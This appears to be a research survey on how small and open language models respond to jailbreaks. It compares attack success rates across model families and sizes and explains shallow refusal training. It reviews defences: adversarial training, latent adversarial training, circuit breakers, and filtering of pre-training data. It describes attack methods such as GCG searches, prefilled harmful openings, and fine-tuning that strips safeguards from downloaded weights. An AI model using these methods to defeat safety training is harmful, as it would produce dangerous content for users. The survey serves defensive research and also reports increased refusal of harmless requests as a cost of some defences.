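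The same pattern appears among small models in 2026. Wang and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between attack success rates and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Higher-scoring models gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests (−0.71) but more under two jailbreak methods that require the model to follow complicated prompts (+0.54 and +0.55). Part of the weakest models' apparent resistance to these methods comes from failing to understand the prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports evidence for mismatched generalization.

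Deniz and colleagues generated 1,768 new harmful prompts, many based on documented incidents, and compared models' results on them with scores on older, fixed safety tests. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% safe to 51.7%, and Gemma 4 31B from 97.3% to 80.0%, while Qwen3.5 4B rose from 85.2% to 98.6%. The drops exaggerate the effect of new wording, because the researchers selected prompts partly for difficulty and because the older score also includes two tests of offensive language. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on the new prompts and on the older tests that measure refusal. Refusal training therefore carries over to new wording to some extent, but much better in some models than in others.

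Refusal training also works better on some subjects than on others. Hate speech was among the best subjects for Wang and colleagues' models, and it had the lowest failure rate in Deniz and colleagues' test, about 8% on average, compared with about 22% for cyber threats. This may be because hateful requests are recognizable from their vocabulary, while requests for technical instructions can look much like ordinary work. Uneven coverage in the training data could also explain the difference, but outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish that data.

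### Refusal in the first few tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues added a third explanation, that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then tested base models, which have had no refusal training, by starting the models' answers with various refusal phrases.

| Base model | Harmful answers, no opening supplied | Harmful answers, refusal phrase supplied |
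|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1–16.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0–14.1% |

The base models looked almost as safe as the chat models when their responses began with a few words of refusal, such as "I cannot". In ordinary text, people who write this seldom go on to do what they declined, and a base model has learned this pattern. Refusal training can therefore succeed by making such an opening likely while leaving the rest of the model's behavior nearly unchanged.

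The chat models seem to have learned this shortcut. The probabilities that the chat and base models gave to each token of a harmful answer differed mostly over the first few tokens. When an answer began without a refusal, little stopped it from continuing, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at stopping later.

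Later work suggests that a model's activations contain enough information to identify a harmful answer, but that this information doesn't normally stop the model from continuing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the model's turn partway through an answer and read the activations at that point. They distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer the further the answer had gone.

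*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the effects of refusal training in current models as concentrated in the first few tokens. It also shows that this can be avoided by training a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before responding. The training then changes probabilities throughout the assessment.

Training a model to start cautiously is not enough either, because it may still go on to comply. Wang and colleagues saw models begin with a refusal and then comply, and the largest Gemma 3 model sometimes opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full.

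### How often small models give harmful answers

The broadest evaluation of small models, by Wang and colleagues, covers 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. A 13B classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. In earlier work, its judgments matched people's about 93% of the time.

Of the 59 models, 36 (61.0%) had an average attack success rate above 40%. Even without a jailbreak, 22 of the 59 (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. The immediate problem for those 22 models is weak or missing refusal training. The Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 models did better, but their average attack success rates were still high, between 29% and 39%. An average across jailbreak methods is a poor measure of ordinary use, however, because few people try any of them.

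### Is smallness the cause?

Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, StableLM 2 12B and Qwen3 14B, in the same way. The table shows attack success rates in percent for these and some smaller models.

| Model | Plain requests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B Chat | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 18.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7 | 45.2 |
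| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1 | 39.3 |

The StableLM 2 family gives the best support for the idea that small size makes models less safe. Its 1.6B models gave harmful answers to plain requests three to four times as often as the 12B model. But the difference in the averages is much smaller, and two of the jailbreak methods worked better on the 12B model than on either 1.6B model. The two 1.6B models differ by 14 points on plain requests, which their size can't explain.

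Other families don't follow the StableLM pattern. Qwen3 4B did about as well as Qwen3 14B, and the larger Llama 3.2 model did worse than the smaller one. In the older Qwen1.5 family, the 0.5B and 4B models each gave harmful answers to 11.4% of plain requests, while the 1.8B model did so for 52.9%. Across all 59 models, the correlation between size and average attack success rate was only +0.11.

Distilled reasoning models give stronger evidence for the role of training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from the reasoning traces of a much larger model, and its average attack success rate was 28.9%. In nearly all its traces, the model began by working out how to do what the user had asked, without considering whether to do it. Wang and colleagues also tested two other 1.5B models, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety. Their averages were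 6.7% and 1.6%, so a 1.5B model can learn to resist most of these attacks. The 7B version of the original distilled model gave harmful answers to 51.4% of plain requests, compared with 27.1% for the 1.5B version. These figures count only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would score even better.

In tests on the Qwen2.5 series, models shrunk by quantization had slightly lower attack success rates than the originals.

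### Gemma by size and generation

Deniz and colleagues found that the larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family were less safe. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% for the 1B model, 8.6% for 4B, 15.6% for 12B and 14.5% for 27B. On the older safety tests, the same four models had scored within about one point of each other. In the researchers' examples, the 1B model refused outright or kept to general advice, while the 27B model supplied detailed instructions.

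The breakdown by subject implies that the Gemma 3 models answered a different set of prompts from the other models, so their rates are comparable only with one another. The main results give the 27B model a safe rate of 85.5%, but a separate table comparing two judges gives 13.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure would make the 27B model far less safe, so the direction of the comparison would not change.

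Newer Gemma generations haven't always been safer than older ones. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automatic search that adapted harmful prompts to one model from each generation. An attack counted as successful if a judge found the answer harmful and not a refusal. The table gives percentages, and its last column counts all non-refusals to the adapted prompts, including harmless ones.

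| Model | Original prompts | Adapted prompts | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.2 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 19.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3 | 33.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6 | 12.3 | 33.9 |

Gemma 3 did worst on every measure and Gemma 4 did best. Mitra ran the search three times for each model, and every Gemma 3 run gave a higher rate than every run for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, a complete separation like this would occur by chance 10% of the time, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. Adding image processing, which Gemma 3 was the first of these generations to have, may have disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also processes images and did better.

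The models differ in size as well as generation. The Gemma 4 model tested has 31 billion parameters, so its 12.3% is not evidence about the small Gemma 4 models. Neither Mitra nor Deniz and colleagues tested E2B, E4B or the 12B model. Google DeepMind reports that, in tests without safety filters, Gemma 4 models of every size produced few policy violations and showed major improvements in safety over earlier Gemma models, but it publishes no figures.

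Jailbreak prompts adapted to one model generation seldom worked on another. Prompts adapted to earlier generations succeeded against Gemma 4 only 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 12.3% for prompts adapted to Gemma 4. A safety test that reuses old jailbreaks can therefore miss most of a new model's remaining vulnerabilities.

### Comparing rates from different tests

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Gemma 3 1B gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of Deniz and colleagues' prompts, but its average attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' study was 38.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, the rates were 15.6% in Deniz and colleagues' study and 33.7% in Mitra's. Differences in the prompts explain much of this variation. One study used a fixed set of jailbreak methods, another generated new prompts for all models, and Mitra searched for each model's weak points.

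Measured safety also depends on the judge. When Deniz and colleagues had a second safety model re-evaluate the models' answers, the average safe rate rose from 75% to 96%, though both judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Mitra used an 8B model as judge and checked 52 answers with a 70B model. The 70B model gave the same label to 34 of the 46 answers that the 8B model had labeled "harmful", and agreement between the two was weak after correcting for chance. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak, which roughly doubled or tripled the success rates.

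Comparisons are much more reliable within a single study, where models face the same prompts and the same judge. These comparisons provide fairly strong evidence against a simple effect of size, because they include counterexamples from several model families. Causes are harder to establish because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, models in the same family can differ in undisclosed ways, including their training data and safety training.

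### Harmful answers from weak models

The judges in these studies decide whether an answer is harmful, not whether it would help anyone do harm. Wang and colleagues measured how repetitive the harmful answers were. The repetition rate was above 40% in most of the less safe families and about 80% for Dolly, compared with less than 5% for the two larger models. One TinyLlama model, asked for a guide to hurting people, repeated a few generic phrases and gave no usable detail.

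A model's weakness can also lower the attack success rate. MobiLlama 0.5B gave harmful answers to 52.9% of plain requests but to only 1.4% when the attack unfolded over several turns. When a separate model rated the relevance of answers, the model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks scored lowest, so they were probably losing track of the conversation rather than being more careful. This protection disappears as small models improve, because a model that can follow a long math problem can also follow a long jailbreak prompt and give a more useful answer to it.

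## What adversarial training changes and what it costs

Ordinary refusal training uses a fixed set of harmful requests, and a jailbreak puts a request in a form that those examples don't cover. Adversarial training searches for such gaps during training. An inner search looks for the input, or the change to the model's internal state, that makes the current model behave worst. An outer update then changes the parameters to improve the model's behavior in that case. The search then repeats, because the update may have changed where the model is weak.

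In symbols, the developer tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(\alpha_{\delta_i}(x_i)),\; y_i\big)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model itself.
- $x_i$ is a harmful request, and $y_i$ is the response the developer wants, usually a refusal.
- $\alpha_{\delta_i}$ is the attack, which alters the request, and $\delta_i$ is the particular alteration.
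- $\Delta$ is the set of alterations that the search may use.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the wanted response a low probability.

Suppose a model refuses a plain request with probability 0.99. The loss is −log 0.99 = 0.01, so training on that request barely changes the model. If the search finds a version that the model refuses with probability 0.05, the loss is −log 0.05 = 3.0, and training on that version can correct the failure.

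### The cost of searching for text

A search can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount and follow the slope of the loss in small steps. Text doesn't allow this because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Ten tokens from Gemma 4's vocabulary can form about $10^{54}$ different strings, and the search has to run the model to test each candidate.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used GCG, the most effective search they had found against well-defended models. GCG took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card to produce one adversarial prompt for a 7B model. An earlier team had avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, but got poor results.

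To avoid searching for prompts from scratch at every training step, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180. At each of 500 steps, their program took eight prompts from the pool, revised them slightly to work better against the current model, and then updated the model. Every 50 steps, it replaced a fifth of the pool. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for eight prompts at every step would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours.

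Each update was meant to make the harmful answer the search targeted less likely, make a fixed refusal more likely, and keep the model good at predicting ordinary chat answers.

### A Zephyr model with adversarial training

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method, which they call R2D2, to the Mistral 7B base model, using the code for Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the resulting model with Zephyr is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for chat models of that generation. GCG's success rate was 69.4% against Zephyr and 5.5% against the R2D2 model. The average success rate over all the test methods was 62.7% against Zephyr and 19.1% against the R2D2 model, and their MT-Bench scores were 7.34 and 6.0, respectively.

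Two differences between the models complicate the comparison. Only Zephyr had gone through DPO. Its developers had measured 6.64 on MT-Bench after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the missing DPO could account for about half of the lost points. Zephyr also had no refusal training, so ordinary refusal training would probably have produced some of the gain in safety.

The next table gives attack success rates in percent for 200 self-contained harmful requests. In PAIR and TAP, another language model repeatedly rewords the request.

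| Kind of prompt | Zephyr | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0 | 1.0 |
| GCG, the method used in training | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 |

The protection extended well beyond GCG, but hardly at all to PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are least like those in training. It was also incomplete on a separate set of 100 plain requests that came with background text for the task, where the success rate fell only from 86% to 48%. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different methods at once, which would make the search take more computation.

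### Training on internal states

Latent adversarial training leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the activations it produces partway through the model. Activations, unlike tokens, can change by any amount, so the search for an attack can take small steps, as it does with images. One change to the activations may also stand in for many different wordings, because the middle layers represent a text more abstractly than its tokens do.

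Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They searched for the change that made a particular harmful answer most likely, then trained the model to refuse despite that change. They altered four layers and limited the size of each change. They generated the harmful answers with Zephyr, which produced them readily.

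The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as percentages. The last column gives results for refusal training combined with adversarial changes to both the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the model's input) and the later activations.

| Test | Original | More refusal training | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
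| Harmful opening supplied | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training alone stopped most of the successful attacks in three of the four tests, but PAIR succeeded more often afterwards. The adversarial changes cut the remaining successes by at least half and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. They took nine times as much computation as refusal training, measured in passes through the model. In the same team's tests on Llama 2 7B, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training. The difference in GPU-hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as the team's method. The researchers still found prompts by hand that got past the adversarially trained Llama 3 model.

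Circuit breakers also work on activations but involve no inner search, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, present them as an alternative to adversarial training. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both models on the same texts. On harmful answers, training makes the new model's activations as unlike the original's as possible. On harmless conversations, it keeps them the same. The loss is

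$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_s, h'_s)\big) + c_r \,\lVert h_r - h'_r \rVert$$

- $h_s$ and $h'_s$ are the original and new models' activations on a harmful text.
- $h_r$ and $h'_r$ are the same for a harmless text.
- $\cos$ is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
- $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. All the weight is on the harmful texts at first, and by the end it is split equally.

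If the model starts a harmful answer, its activations no longer lead to a sensible continuation. This addresses a weakness of refusal training, which mostly affects the first few tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 76.7% | 7.60 |
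| Mistral 7B with R2D2 | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

The method's protection depends on which harmful answers are in the training data, but not on how a prompt elicits a harmful answer. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm, each version gave strong protection in its own category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on cybercrime did.

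Later tests tailored to a particular defense have lowered many reported scores, including those for circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the robustness of circuit breakers may have been overestimated.

### Refusing harmless requests

The two methods that work on internal states lowered the models' chat scores less than R2D2 did, but circuit breakers made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3, even though the harmless training texts included requests that only sound dangerous.

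Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and users make them directly, then based on Zou and colleagues' figures for Llama 3, circuit breakers would prevent about one harmful answer and cause about 40 unnecessary refusals. The trade-off looks better if many users try jailbreaks, because the original model does worse against them.

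Latent adversarial training had a smaller effect in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, which used harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 7B complied with 97.6% of them before training and 96.2% after it, and Llama 3 8B still complied with 99.8% after training. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they would have missed evasive answers that didn't contain one.

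### Does robustness grow with size?

Comparing released chat models can't isolate the effect of size, because models of different sizes often differ in training too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

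Most of the tests used classifiers, which decide, for example, whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. These tasks have definite right answers, so no judge has to decide whether an attack worked. Attack success was the share of examples that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. GCG attacks succeeded on almost all film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words.

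The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially, adding 200 newly attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each example takes more computation to process. They kept any initial advantage, but adversarial training didn't widen it.

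Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. In training, the adversarial text always came at the end of the prompt. When the researchers moved it slightly earlier, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones lost more. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. They counted the arithmetic operations used to attack one example and those used for adversarial training, each as a fraction of the operations used to pre-train the model. They then calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size tested, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage,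 but that is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

The evidence from chat models is mixed. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted GCG better, which they attribute to the models' safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* tested the 0.5B, 3B and 7B models from the same family.

A 2026 study found that larger models took more computation to attack, but their robustness didn't necessarily increase to the same degree, and the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families, at sizes from 7B to 70B. These results suggest that size helps a model learn from safety training but can't replace it.

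### Safeguards on downloaded weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use separate programs to filter each prompt and answer, and can update these filters when a new jailbreak appears. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Zou and colleagues also tested a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops an answer when it detects harm. On Llama 3 8B, the classifier reduced average attack success over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. But anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out, because it is separate from the weights, where circuit breakers are built in.

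Fine-tuning can undo these stronger safeguards, as it can ordinary refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undid the existing methods. In the same study, continued training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breakers, even when they were combined with latent adversarial training.

A likely reason is that training after pre-training mostly suppresses a model's knowledge and leaves it in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried to train potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security out of Zephyr. Retraining on two texts recovered, on average, 74.7% of the lost test performance, and 59.9% when the original training had included latent adversarial training.

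### Filtering the pre-training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the weights from the start. They trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter had two stages:

- A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which a larger model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents.
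- A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged. A milder version used the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9%. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to training computation.

To measure the effect, the researchers used questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer to 46% of the original questions, so they removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

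The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered-out knowledge either.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The researchers' runs took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. They argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time, because the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They leave open how much text an attacker would need.

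Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Filtering also does not seem to work for every kind of harm. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against harms that require precise technical facts, because those facts come from a small number of documents. A model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any special knowledge. It may even need to have seen harmful text to recognize what it should refuse.

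The experiment covered one subject and one model size, and the models had no chat training, so its results may not carry over directly to a finished chat model. Only developers who pre-train their own models can use the method. A group that starts from someone else's published weights has to accept whatever they already contain.
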